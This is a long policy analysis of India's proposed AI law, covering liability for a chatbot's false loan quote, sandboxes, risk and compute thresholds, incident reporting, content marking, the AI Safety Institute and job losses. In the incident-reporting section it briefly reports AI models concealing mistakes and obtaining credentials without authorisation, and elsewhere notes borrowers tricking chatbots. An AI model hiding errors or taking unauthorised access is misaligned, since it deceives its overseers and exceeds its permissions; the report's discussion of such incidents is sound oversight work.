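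Holding government agencies to the same standard as companies need not mean imposing the same penalties. Taxpayers would ultimately pay any fine imposed on a welfare department, and the family that lost its rice ration might get nothing. An order to restore the benefit, with arrears, would be more useful. The drafters would also have to decide whether to allow exemptions. The DPDP Act lets the central government exempt its own agencies on grounds such as security and public order, and a similar clause in an AI Act could leave police facial recognition outside the law.

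### Who pays for the false loan quote

The lender's chatbot promised a customer 11 per cent interest and no fee, when the real terms were 16 per cent and a 2 per cent fee. On a loan of 500,000 rupees, repaid monthly over three years, she pays about 43,500 rupees more in interest and a fee of 10,000 rupees. If a new Act treats the whole 53,500 rupees as her loss, which company pays depends on the liability rule Parliament chooses and, under fault-based liability, on the cause of the mistake.

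| Cause of the false quote | Fault-based liability | Strict liability for the developer | Shared liability by role |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender uploaded an old rate sheet | Lender pays | Developer pays | Lender pays |
| The developer released an update that it knew garbled figures | Developer pays | Developer pays | Lender pays the customer, then recovers the money from the developer |
| Both companies took reasonable care | Customer bears the loss | Developer pays | Lender pays the customer, and the Act sets any division |

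Under fault-based liability, the customer must show that a company was careless and that its carelessness caused her loss. This is fair to companies that test their products properly, and it rewards them for doing so. But carelessness is hard for her to prove, because the lender has the rate sheet and the chat logs, the developer has the test results, and she may have only a screenshot. The Act could presume fault when a company fails to produce its records, which would also give companies a reason to keep them. The European Commission proposed such a presumption in 2022 but withdrew the proposal in 2025. Even with a presumption, she would recover nothing if both companies proved they had been careful. An Act based on fault should therefore leave her existing consumer claim against the lender intact, or she could end up worse off than she is now.

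If the developer is strictly liable, she does not have to prove that it was careless. In the pure form shown in the table, she has to prove only that the model gave a false answer and that she lost money because of it. The developer is often the richest company involved and the only one that can correct the model itself. But it would also have to pay for losses caused by the lender's old rate sheet, which it never saw. The lender would have less reason to check its own data, and the developer would raise its prices or forbid customers to use the model for lending. She might also have to collect from a company in California, and with an open-weight model there might be no developer to pay her.

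Legislators usually limit strict liability more than this. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. An injured person does not have to prove carelessness but must still prove that the product was defective. The rules cover injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial losses such as an overpriced loan. Strict liability is easier to justify when an AI system physically injures someone who had no dealings with any of the companies.

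Shared liability can mean several things. In the version in the table, the lender compensates the customer because it chose to use the chatbot and profits from the loan. The two companies then divide the cost according to who controlled what went wrong. If a court put 70 per cent of the responsibility on the developer, the lender would pay the customer 53,500 rupees and recover 37,450 from the developer. An Act could instead make each company pay the customer only its own share, but she would then have to pursue the developer abroad for most of her money.

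The drafters would also have to deal with contracts, because a developer's standard terms may make the lender bear every loss, in which case the Act's division of responsibility would have no effect. A large bank can negotiate better terms, but a small finance company usually can't. The Act could forbid developers to exclude liability for defects they knew about, and let companies of similar size agree on the rest.

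None of the three designs fully deals with the other customer in the example, whose account number the chatbot revealed. He may have lost no money, and his right to compensation under section 43A ends in May 2027. An AI Act could give him a new right, but it would be odd if he could claim for a leak by a chatbot and not for one from an ordinary database. Amending the DPDP Act would be more consistent.

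### The design that the public record favours

On balance, the public record supports sharing liability by role, with some attention to fault. The best evidence is the accountability principle in the AI Governance Guidelines, which bases responsibility on function, risk and care. That principle does not settle whether the lender should pay the customer first, but it is hard to reconcile with making the developer pay for everything.

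The Data Security Council of India, an industry body with a seat on TPEC, takes a similar approach in a liability guide released on 30 October. The guide covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision and often combine products from several vendors. According to Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026), it uses existing legal doctrines to map responsibility across the companies involved and proposes no new standards. The council calls it a discussion paper and has invited comments from industry. Its preference for existing doctrines is not surprising, since its members would be subject to any new liability rules.

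Manish Mohta, the founder of Learningspiral.ai, told Outlook Business that liability should be "proportionate and shared among all involved parties". He included users, who he thinks should use AI appropriately. Sharing liability with users makes sense when a borrower tricks a chatbot into offering her a loan at 1 per cent, but not when she asks an ordinary question and believes the answer.

Officials' statements in 2026 are less specific. In April, the unnamed official called for both developers and at least some deployers to be accountable, but did not say how to divide responsibility between them. In October, Vaishnaw said technology companies must bear significant responsibility for preventing harm, according to Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month*. His statement is consistent with any of the three designs. No official seems to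 have publicly proposed strict liability for developers, although one of the two private experts may have done so in a draft for the ministry.

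## Writing the operating rules: limits, testing and sandboxes

In April, officials described to the press a framework with "clearer boundaries and regulatory sandboxes that AI products and services must not overstep", in Aryan's wording. This treats sandboxes as limits, but a sandbox normally loosens the rules for a trial. EnterpriseAM's summary of the same report lists "operating perimeters" and testing sandboxes separately, which is probably what the official meant. A law can set limits for every company and still let a few run trials under looser rules.

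### Limits and trials in Indian finance

India's financial regulators already use both tools. The securities regulator's rules on algorithmic trading, in force since 1 April 2026, are an example of a boundary. According to Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026), an outside firm that supplies trading software must work through a registered broker, and every order the software places must carry an identifier from the stock exchange. The exchange runs simulation tests, monitors each program's behaviour and must be able to disable its orders immediately. The software firm's orders can reach the market only through companies the regulator supervises, even though the regulator doesn't supervise the firm itself.

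The RBI has run a sandbox since 2019. It usually sets a theme, such as retail payments or fraud prevention, and selects companies from the applicants. Each company agrees with the RBI on how many customers may take part, how much money they may move and when the trial ends. The company then tests its product on real customers, and the RBI evaluates the results. The process takes about nine months. The RBI may relax requirements on a company's finances, track record or management experience, but not those on customer privacy, data security or identity checks. The company remains liable for any harm during the trial, and afterwards it must follow the ordinary rules.

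An AI company has less reason to apply for a sandbox than a payments start-up, which may not be able to operate without the RBI's authorisation. The lender in the earlier example can already put its chatbot online without permission, so a sandbox could offer it little except advice and some reassurance about unclear law. AI sandboxes will become much more useful if Parliament first creates duties that a regulator can relax.

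The AI Governance Guidelines would also give participating companies some legal immunity. *India's AI Policy Landscape* (2026), a critique posted in June, argues that this conflicts with the government's aim of predictable liability. Whether it does depends on whose claims the immunity blocks. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that follows its sandbox plan in good faith cannot be fined under the Act but must still compensate anyone it harms. India could adopt the same rule. A borrower who was given a false interest rate should still be able to claim compensation, even if the lender was testing its system in a sandbox.

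According to Outlook Business' *What is safe harbour and why is India rethinking it*, in July the government was considering sandboxes for AI in finance and public services. Ease My Prep adds that the government planned to consult the RBI and the securities regulator. Public services are the harder case because a family that needs a ration card cannot switch governments the way a borrower can switch lenders. A welfare department could test a new system by running it alongside the old one and comparing the results, without cutting anyone's benefits based on the new system's recommendations.

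Some sandboxes give developers resources without relaxing any rules. BCG's *Shaping the AI Sandbox Ecosystem for the Intelligent Age* describes a framework that the consultancy developed with MeitY and the World Economic Forum. The paper distinguishes regulatory sandboxes from "innovation" and hybrid ones. An innovation sandbox typically provides computing power, data and testing tools. The government could offer these without a new law, and a small Indian developer might find them more useful than an exemption from rules.

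### Bans on named uses

The simplest kind of operating rule forbids a particular use of AI. Since February 2025, the EU has banned several, including inferring employees' emotions at work (except for medical or safety reasons) and mass scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Companies have to check their products against the list, which costs most of them very little because few sell products with uses close to the banned ones. The maximum fine for a banned use is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

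Authorities depend on complaints, journalists and inspections to find violations, because a company that sells a banned product is unlikely to report it. Companies can also redescribe a product to avoid the wording of a ban, and a list of bans becomes outdated. The EU has already had to extend its list through a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, which bans using AI to create non-consensual sexual content and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

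*India's AI Policy Landscape* suggests banning "unauthorized mass biometric profiling" and "dark patterns" that harm consumers, meaning designs that trick people into choices they did not intend. The ban on dark patterns would add little, because the government issued guidelines against them under the Consumer Protection Act in 2023. The effect of the profiling ban would depend on who could authorise profiling. If the Home Affairs ministry could authorise police facial recognition itself, the ban would mostly restrict private companies.

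### Duties that rise with risk

The EU mainly sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do and imposes heavier duties on the riskier ones. A developer of a high-risk system, such as one that scores people's creditworthiness, must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works, keep logs and allow for human oversight. For most high-risk uses, the developer assesses its own compliance before the product goes on sale, and the authorities can demand the documents later.

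A company has good reason to argue that its product belongs in a lower category, and even an honest classification can miss serious losses. In the EU, the lender's chatbot would count as high-risk and face heavier duties if it decided who could borrow. If it only described loans, it would probably not count as high-risk, though the company would have to make sure customers knew they were talking to a machine. The customer who received the false quote would therefore get little help from the heavier duties, although the mistake cost her 53,500 rupees.

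The EU has also struggled to introduce these duties on time. European standards bodies were late writing the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow, and the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. A later edition of Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* says the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those rules were due to apply.

| EU AI Act provision | Start date |
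|---|---|
| First bans on named uses | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI; labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on non-consensual sexual content and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as credit scoring and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

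Pattanaik wants India to borrow the EU's risk-based design and learn from the EU's mistakes. The clearest lesson is that standards should be ready before a government sets a date for the duties that depend on them. Companies that prepared early for the EU's original deadline spent money sooner than they needed to, and companies may be slower to believe the next government that sets a deadline.

Vietnam has a similar law, which took effect on 1 March 2026. Khaitan & Co's spring edition describes it as comprehensive and risk-based, with different obligations across an AI system's life. Providers classify their own systems into three levels of risk before release and notify the government of those in the upper two. Systems already in use got 12 months to comply, or 18 if they are used in health, education or finance, so many of the duties will not apply to existing products until 2027. It is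 too early to know whether Vietnamese officials can check providers' classifications, which is what India would most need to learn from Vietnam.

Some people in Indian industry would accept binding rules for particular uses of AI. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, told Business Standard (*AI agents raise safety concerns*, 2026) that India is "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models". He wants voluntary rules for models and binding ones for their use in hiring, credit, insurance and public services. This would work for most ordinary harms, because a company that uses a model, such as a lender with a chatbot, chooses what it does. But the developer of a model with dangerous hacking abilities would have no legal duty to test it.

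### Duties triggered by a model's capability

Rules can also depend on what a model can do, regardless of how people use it. Because capability is hard to measure before testing, the EU uses the amount of computation in training as a first indicator. It presumes a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to the model and fine the developer. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, has a threshold ten times as high.

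Developers can estimate the number of calculations in advance. A common approximation is six times the number of adjustable values in the model times the number of word fragments in its training data. A model with 100 billion values, trained on 15 trillion fragments, would need about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the EU threshold.

Such a threshold would affect few Indian developers. Nadkarni reports that the government has approved 9.3 million hours of computing on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, across 237 projects. If one developer used all those hours on chips like Nvidia's H100, running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, it could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ calculations. Because the hours are divided among 237 projects, they are very unlikely to take any one project past 10²⁵, although some companies have chips of their own. The usual worry about burdening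 start-ups is therefore weak for this type of rule.

Computing power is still an imperfect measure. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, and a small model trained on a larger one's answers can acquire some of its skills with little computing. A regulator also has to rely largely on the developer's figures. The law could let officials add a model to the list when tests show dangerous abilities, as the EU does, but the officials would need people who can run those tests. A foreign developer could also respond by withholding its best model from India, which would deprive Indian companies of the model without making it safer elsewhere.

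### Approval before launch

The strictest option is to require companies to get permission before releasing a model. MeitY briefly tried this in March 2024, when it issued an advisory requiring platforms to get approval for under-tested models without specifying what test they had to pass. A regulator can easily check whether a product has approval, but deciding whether it deserves approval is much harder, and a regulator with too few engineers will either delay everything or approve products based on the company's own documents. Developers also update their models often. Requiring approval for each update might lead companies to postpone safety fixes, but without that requirement, the model people use could soon differ from the one that was approved.

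Other governments have become more interested in checks before release. Bhutia's *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending* (June 2026) discusses a new order from Donald Trump on pre-release screening. The following month, MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, pointed out that the United States, once the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now regulating access to some of the most advanced models. Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) reports that he wanted "guardrails that AI platforms must follow", as long as they didn't stifle innovation, but this falls short of proposing a licence.

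Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the chief technology officer of AiEnsured, told Business Standard that India needs an independent regulator able to demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay an unsafe release. He specialises in AI testing, so he may be more inclined than most to see a need for it. But his proposal is better than a general licence, because companies could launch by default and the regulator could concentrate on the few products that worried it. The law would also need to make developers of the most capable models give notice before release, so that the regulator had time to act.

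### Reporting incidents

Suppose the lender's chatbot quoted the wrong interest rate to 3,000 people over a week. The lender's existing duty to report cyber incidents to CERT-In would not apply, because a wrong answer is not a security breach. The lender might correct the rate sheet and tell nobody. If the fault was in the developer's model, other lenders using it could be making the same mistake without knowing it.

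A duty to report AI incidents would require the lender to keep logs, work out how many people the mistake affected and tell a regulator. The regulator could compare the lender's report with customers' complaints and with reports from other companies that use the same model. Such duties usually fail because companies don't notice the problem, or interpret "serious incident" narrowly when they do. Heavy fines for the incident itself make this worse because they give companies a reason not to report it.

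*India's AI Policy Landscape* proposes a national reporting system linked to CERT-In and to the sectoral regulators' databases. Individual reports would be confidential enough to encourage companies to file them, and the combined results would be public enough for others to learn from. The AI Governance Guidelines also included a national incident database, which the consultancy EY's page *AI governance guidelines* praised as a way to base later rules on experience instead of hypothetical fears. A purely voluntary database would serve that purpose poorly, because it would mostly contain incidents that companies did not mind disclosing.

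Some developers disclose embarrassing failures. Business Standard reported in September that OpenAI had described six cases in which its models behaved unexpectedly, including by concealing mistakes and obtaining credentials without authorisation. But OpenAI chose what to publish and when. Reporting duties are probably the best place for India to start, because they would place little burden on careful companies and give officials evidence for writing the other rules.

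### The techno-legal approach

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, often argues that legal duties alone will not be enough. Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, quotes him saying that "AI cannot be regulated by just having a law" and needs a "techno-legal approach", in which industry would have a large role. Under this approach, the law sets a duty and software carries out part of it. The exchange identifiers on trading orders already work this way. The lender could similarly add a program that blocks any interest rate not on its current rate sheet. The program would catch a rate the model had invented, but not a mistake in the sheet.

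Marks showing where content came from are the most developed example for AI. The IT Rules already require such marks, which must include a unique identifier, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India*. One common design works in three steps:

1. The tool that generates an image computes a short digital fingerprint from the image file.
2. It stores the fingerprint in a record with details such as the tool's name and the date, and signs the record with a secret key.
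3. A platform checks the signature with the matching public key and computes the fingerprint again. If both match, nobody has altered the image or the record since the tool signed it.

The signature is very hard to forge but easy to lose. A screenshot copies the picture but not the record, and many websites strip metadata from uploads. A watermark, a faint pattern spread through the image, survives screenshots and compression better, but heavy editing or another AI model can remove it. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can often switch the marking off. Marks therefore identify the work of people who use mainstream tools and don't try to hide it, but rarely the work of fraudsters.

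Platforms have to judge unmarked content with detection software, which makes mistakes. A platform might receive a million unmarked videos a day, of which 50,000 are AI-generated. A detector that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of genuine videos would flag 45,000 AI videos and 19,000 genuine ones. About 30 per cent of the flagged videos would be genuine, even though the detector sounds accurate. If a rule required the platform to remove every flagged video, it would take down 19,000 genuine videos a day.

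Marks may be more useful for authentic material. A bank could sign its videos, and customers' phones could warn them when a message supposedly from the bank had no valid signature. This would work only if phones and messaging apps checked the signatures, and a law could require the largest companies to add this check.

Software can enforce a duty only if someone can express it precisely. A program can check whether a quoted rate appears on a list, but it cannot decide whether a loan is unfair or a bank took reasonable care. If companies build the compliance tools as well as the products, officials also need a way to test the tools. Public agencies now depend on vendors' own safety certificates and struggle to check them, according to *India's AI Policy Landscape*. The government could start with its own purchases. Aryan reports that it plans to approve a list of companies that can bid for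 AI projects in central and state departments. It could make logging, marking and independent testing conditions of those contracts without waiting for Parliament.

### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

The government's own testing capacity is supposed to come from the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which Vaishnaw announced in January 2025. It has a hub-and-spoke structure, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). The hub is part of the IndiaAI Mission, and universities, companies and other partners carry out the projects. When IndiaAI invited applications in May 2025, it said each partner would set up a "cell" and the institute would divide the work by expertise. This arrangement makes good use of researchers who wouldn't move to a government office, but it could also let companies help design tests for products like their own.

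Most of the known projects are research and tools. The first eight included work on auditing algorithms and on machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular information from a trained model, according to a government answer in the Rajya Sabha (2024), Parliament's upper house. If unlearning became reliable, it would help developers erase personal data under the DPDP Act. Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI scales up safe AI efforts with cutting edge solutions* describes several later projects:

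- The Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur is working on software to detect cloned voices in real time.
- Digital Futures Lab and Karya are studying gender bias in language models for agriculture.
- Globals ITES and the Indian Institute of Information Technology Dharwad are building Anvil, which evaluates language models partly by simulating attacks on them.

Nadkarni reports that the IndiaAI Mission was supporting thirteen such projects by late July 2026. According to Lokmat Times, a government white paper on the techno-legal approach makes the institute the primary centre for "evaluating, testing, and ensuring the safety of AI systems".

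It is unclear whether the institute has tested the most advanced models or has agreements with their developers. It could test a public chatbot through an ordinary paid account, and a tool like Anvil might help. It would need the developer's cooperation to examine a model before release or with its safeguards switched off. The mandate IndiaAI published in 2025 covers research, frameworks, training and preparation for the next generation of AI, but does not include the power to demand access. The institute was not created by an Act of Parliament, so it could not compel a company to provide access on its own authority.

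India's AI Safety Institute could test models even without the legal power to demand access. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements, and India has so many chatbot users that large developers have a commercial reason to cooperate. But under a voluntary agreement, a developer may refuse access when a test is likely to embarrass it. Parliament could give a regulator the power to demand access and let the institute do the technical work. It would also be sensible to separate the institute from the IndiaAI Mission, which funds Indian models that the institute may have to criticise.

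The institute may be most valuable for tests that foreign bodies are unlikely to run. Padmanabhuni wants AI systems tested in Indian languages and regional accents, and for bias by gender, caste, religion and income. A model that explains a loan correctly in English may make mistakes in Maithili, and a British or American tester would probably miss them.

### The risk framework for new services

Officials have said little about which of these methods they prefer. On 22 July, Ojha wrote that the new law might set a broad AI risk framework for companies launching AI-based services in India. Outlook Business adds that the risk guidelines could define safeguards and responsibilities for companies that develop or deploy AI. Neither account gives risk categories, tests or penalties. Anantam IAS notes that the government released no draft bill with that week's reports, so all of this could change.

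The framework might cover AI agents. According to Ease My Prep, the government is considering how much autonomy they should have and whether they may keep and reuse data. "Autonomy" is too vague for a legal limit, but a rule could name the actions that need a person's approval. For example, a lender's agent could answer questions and fill in forms by itself, but an employee would have to approve each loan before any money moved. This safeguard would fail if employees approved loans without reading them, so an inspector would have to check how often they rejected the agent's proposals and how long they took to review each one.

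Vaishnaw's October outline of the coming regulations mentioned safety and security, a "human-first approach", skills, inclusion and limits on harm. The outline is broad enough to fit nearly any design. It leaves open whether a company would have to assess its own product, file the assessment with MeitY or wait for a response, and the cost to a small company would differ greatly between the three.

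If Ojha's description is exact, the emphasis on new services creates a problem, because ChatGPT and its main competitors are already available in India. Their developers regularly replace the models behind them, and if a new model under an old name did not count as a new service, the largest companies could avoid the framework for years while every start-up had to follow it. The law could instead apply to all services after a transition period, as Vietnam's does, and require a new assessment whenever a developer substantially changed the model.

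## Sorting AI uses by readiness and preparing for job losses

Three of AIGEG's nine tasks deal with effects that AI can have even when it passes every safety test. A lender's chatbot, for example, could put the lender's call centre staff out of work. MeitY took these tasks from the Economic Survey, the government's annual economic report, which the Chief Economic Adviser's office writes. The 2025-26 edition, published in January 2026, has a chapter on AI titled *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*.

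### The Economic Survey's argument

The government's economists advised against centring India's strategy on the largest AI models. Training such models takes money, chips, electricity and water, all of which are scarce in India. They preferred small models built for particular jobs in health, farming and other sectors, which can run on a phone or an ordinary computer. To examine the large-model approach, they simulated ten years of data centre growth. Even with easy finance and strong demand, many operators spent much of that time waiting for chips from abroad. The simulation used assumed numbers and was not a forecast, but it suggests that money alone would not be enough.

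The economists also worried that companies trying to cut costs might replace office workers with AI faster than the economy can create other work. But if India delays adoption to protect jobs, its companies may remain unproductive. The economists therefore thought the government should try to control the pace of adoption.

Their main evidence came from employment in American professional, business and information services from March 2016 to July 2025. After December 2022, around when ChatGPT appeared, employment in these services rose less for a given rise in national output than it had before. They found no such change in the rest of the private sector. They did not claim that AI was the cause, and American technology companies were also cutting back in those years after over-hiring during the pandemic.

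The chapter is less careful with other people's research. A 2025 paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported a 13 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but the chapter cites it as showing only a minor difference in job prospects between occupations with high and low exposure. India's IT companies recruit heavily from this age group.

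The economists proposed an AI Economic Council to manage the pace of adoption. It would assess effects on workers before major deployments, match adoption to the supply of skills, and set strict limits on uses such as worker surveillance. They wanted it to be separate from the coordinating group in the AI Governance Guidelines, but MeitY combined the two in AIGEG. The same ten people therefore have to promote AI and recommend delaying it when too many jobs are at risk.

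The economists also wanted the government to oversee AI through existing sectoral regulators "rather than through a single omnibus AI law". The unified legal framework that officials described in April departs from that advice.

### Deploy, pilot or defer

AIGEG's memorandum asks it to sort AI uses into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". MeitY listed four criteria but did not define them. On a plain reading, they ask:

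- **Data availability:** can developers get enough reliable data for this use?
- **Skills:** are there people who can build, operate and check the system?
- **Legal frameworks:** do existing rules cover the likely problems?
- **Capacity for labour adjustment:** can workers who lose their tasks find or train for other work?

The ratings below are illustrative, from 1 (not ready) to 5 (ready). AIGEG does not appear to have published any of its own.

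| Use | Data | Skills | Law | Labour adjustment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop advice | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.25 |
| Screening of medical images | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Automated customer service | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3.75 |

Crop advice gets a low rating for data because government departments and companies keep their agricultural records in incompatible formats. *Bharat for AI* (2026), a report by the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, finds no coherent national framework for combining them. It is also unclear who would pay if bad advice ruined a harvest. But few farmers have a personal adviser whom the software could replace, and Krishnan thinks real-time advice could have a huge impact, according to Metro Vaartha.

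Health workers in eastern India already use portable AI-assisted devices to screen for oral cancer at primary health centres, according to the Economic Survey 2025-26. India's medical device rules cover diagnostic software, and specialists are scarce, so screening tools would mostly supplement their work. The shortage also limits the skills rating, because specialists have to confirm suspicious results and treat patients.

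Companies can use years of call recordings and chat logs to automate customer service, and Indian software firms know how to build the systems. The difficulty is that many workers could lose their jobs. In a study reported by Rozana Spokesman, customer service representatives are among the occupations that AI affects most, and Indian call centres employ many young people.

The memorandum doesn't specify how to weight the criteria or what rating a use needs for each category. AIGEG could, for example, label a use "deploy" if its ratings average at least 3.5, "pilot" if they average from 2.5 up to 3.5, and "defer" if the average is lower. It could instead use the lowest rating, with 3 or more meaning "deploy", 2 "pilot" and 1 "defer".

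| Method | Crop advice | Medical images | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria count equally | Pilot | Deploy | Deploy |
| Labour counts for 40 per cent, the others for 20 each | Deploy | Deploy | Pilot |
| Lowest rating decides | Pilot | Deploy | Defer |

Customer service can fall into any of the three categories without a change in its ratings. The thresholds also matter. If AIGEG required an average of 4 for deployment, none of the three uses would qualify under either set of weights. An average seems a poor method here because a high rating for data can offset a low one for job losses, even though good data doesn't help a call-centre worker who is dismissed. Classifying each use by its lowest rating would give job losses more importance, but it could also hold up most office automation.

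A larger omission is that none of the criteria measures whether a system works. A cancer detector that missed a third of tumours could still have plenty of data, trained operators, clear rules and no effect on jobs. The economists wanted every major deployment to show a credible path to a net social and economic benefit, but MeitY did not include that test in the criteria.

AIGEG would also have to decide how broadly to define each AI use. "Customer service" could mean a chatbot that answers questions when the call centre is closed, or one that replaces 5,000 employees. AI crop advice might be ready in a state with good digital land records but not in one without them.

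### Public funding and retraining

Officials expected to fund a few uses in health care, agriculture and education, which would have 12 to 18 months to show results. If the period began in April 2026, it would end between April and October 2027. Aryan names no projects and gives no budget.

The short deadline suits some projects better than others and could lead officials to fund those whose results are easiest to count. After a year, a clinic can count the people it has screened, but it can't yet show that fewer of them die of cancer. A crop adviser would have only a few growing seasons to show results. The Economic Survey 2025-26 describes a project in Pimpri-Chinchwad, near Pune, that uses AI to monitor 18 classrooms in three schools. It reports more engaged students and more focused teachers, but no improvement in test scores.

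They have many proposals to choose from, including the roughly 762 suggestions from ministries that Nadkarni mentions. The list does not seem to be public, and some of the suggestions may have come from an earlier exercise. According to ThePrint's *Ministries get marching orders to ready roadmap* (2026), Cabinet Secretary T. V. Somanathan asked every ministry to describe its present and possible uses of AI by March. Rating 762 suggestions on four criteria would take 3,048 judgments. AIGEG has no staff of its own, so ministries might rate their own proposals, and they would probably rate most of them as ready.

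Officials planned to ask industry which jobs AI is most likely to affect, and then design retraining for the people in them, according to EnterpriseAM. Companies know best which tasks they are automating, but they have reasons to keep planned job cuts quiet. Unions and workers could provide some of the information companies withhold. The memorandum allows AIGEG to consult "other stakeholders", but Vision IAS mentions only industry groups and companies. A week after the first reports of the plan, legal experts said in *Data moats, copyright gaps cloud India's AI plans for machine learning* (Patel, 2026) that the proposed framework could leave the problem of displaced workers unresolved.

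India already has large training programmes. FutureSkills Prime, which MeitY runs with NASSCOM, has 2.53 million registered learners, according to the Press Information Bureau's *AI@Work* (2026). Skilling for AI Readiness had enrolled 134,000 students and teachers by December 2025. These figures count sign-ups and don't measure how many people finished a course or found a job through it.

Most of the programmes also teach AI and other digital skills to students, teachers or technology professionals, but a 45-year-old data-entry clerk may need a different occupation. The government's economists suggested identifying skilled non-office jobs that employers struggle to fill, such as nursing, elderly care and advanced electrical work. This is sensible but would be slow, since a nurse needs years of training.

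### Evidence on Indian jobs

In May, Krishnan acknowledged that concerns remain about AI's effect on cognitive jobs, according to Telecomlive's *AI can boost productivity, governance, financial inclusion in India* (2026). *AI and Jobs*, by Mishra, Kedia and colleagues (2026), provides the most detailed Indian evidence on such jobs. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed 651 people at IT companies in ten cities. Companies reported slightly slower hiring, mainly at entry level, but total employment in the sector kept growing. Demand grew fastest for some of the occupations most exposed to AI, including software developers. In the near future, 44 per cent of respondents expected no major change in employment, 28 per cent growth and 27 per cent a decline.

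The survey is useful but limited. It asked mostly about the direction of change, so it can't be used to count jobs lost or gained. The sample is not fully representative and includes more than one person from some large companies. OpenAI, which sells AI to such companies, supported the study and helped conceive it. According to Rediff's *AI adoption leading to moderation in entry-level hiring* (2026), the researchers noted that the hiring slowdown fits wider industry trends since the pandemic and "cannot be attributed to AI adoption alone".

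Later figures on hiring look worse. The staffing firm Xpheno counted 10,000 openings for technology workers with up to two years of experience, down from 13,000 in May 2026 and 44 per cent lower than a year earlier. Outlook Business' *India Inc's fresher hiring sees steep drop amid AI adoption* lists economic uncertainty and supply chain problems as causes alongside AI. Overall growth in white-collar hiring slowed to 1 per cent in May, according to Business Today's *India Inc cuts entry-level hiring, bets big on high-skilled professionals* (2026). These figures measure recruitment, and a company can stop recruiting without dismissing anyone. But young graduates looking for a first job would feel the effect well before it appeared in total employment.

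Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied the whole economy in *India's Jobs in Transition*. They linked each occupation in seven rounds of the government's labour force survey, from 2018-19 to 2025, to estimates of its exposure to AI. India added almost 104 million jobs in this period. The share of workers in the least exposed fifth of occupations rose by 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points, depending on the measure, and the share in the most exposed fifth rose by 0.6 points. Occupations in the middle barely grew.

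So employment in the most exposed occupations was still growing, which is good evidence that AI had not caused mass job losses in India by 2025. It is weaker evidence about future losses, because much of the growth could have happened before ChatGPT existed, and Ahmed and colleagues caution that adoption is still early.

An occupation is "exposed" if AI could do or help with some of its tasks, whether or not employers use it. Researchers usually borrow exposure estimates from other countries. *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026), a study of caste and AI among Indian graduates, uses two sets based on American occupations and one based partly on data about tasks in Poland. An Indian accounts clerk may do different work from an American or Polish one. Ahmed and colleagues want India to collect its own data on the tasks in each occupation, and AIGEG would need such data for its ten-year roadmap.

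AI's direct threat to Indian jobs may be limited nationally because most Indians don't work in offices. A World Bank report found that finance, business services and information technology are more exposed to automation but provide relatively few jobs in developing countries. It estimated that AI could complement 16.2 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, according to Business Today's *India's white-collar workforce faces a different AI risk* (2026). This average covers many countries, so it doesn't measure how many Indian workers would gain.

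Informal work is the largest gap in the evidence. Company surveys and job advertisements mostly leave it out. The labour force survey includes it, but may not show the harm from AI. If a self-employed typist loses half his customers to a chatbot, he still counts as employed, and the loss appears only in his earnings. The survey measures the earnings of self-employed people poorly because it doesn't ask separately about a business's revenue and costs. More than a third of India's non-farm workers are self-employed, and most of them work alone or with unpaid family members.

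Office job losses can also spread to informal workers. A software engineer who loses her job may stop paying a cook and a driver, whose own jobs have little exposure to AI. Under the memorandum, AIGEG is to plan for informal work, but none of these studies shows how many such workers would need help or where they live.

### Whether "defer" could bind a private company

AIGEG has no legal power over companies, so an insurer could replace its call centre with a chatbot even after the group deferred automated customer service.

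The government could put indirect pressure on companies by controlling access to its data, AI programmes, sandboxes and public contracts, which the Economic Survey 2025-26 describes as the state's most effective lever. This would work on a company that needs official land records to give crop advice, but it would have little effect on an insurer with its own call recordings. The pressure would therefore be weakest for the use that threatens the most jobs.

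Regulators could do more, but only for purposes allowed by the laws that govern them. The Reserve Bank of India could restrict chatbots that mislead bank customers, but protecting call-centre jobs is not part of its role. MeitY's draft rule on advisories would not help much either, because the IT Act offers no obvious basis for an advisory that protects jobs.

India's Industrial Relations Code, in force since November 2025, requires an employer to give affected workers 21 days' notice before changing its methods in a way likely to cost them their jobs. But the employer can normally make the change once the notice period ends, and the Code's definition of a worker excludes managers and many supervisors.

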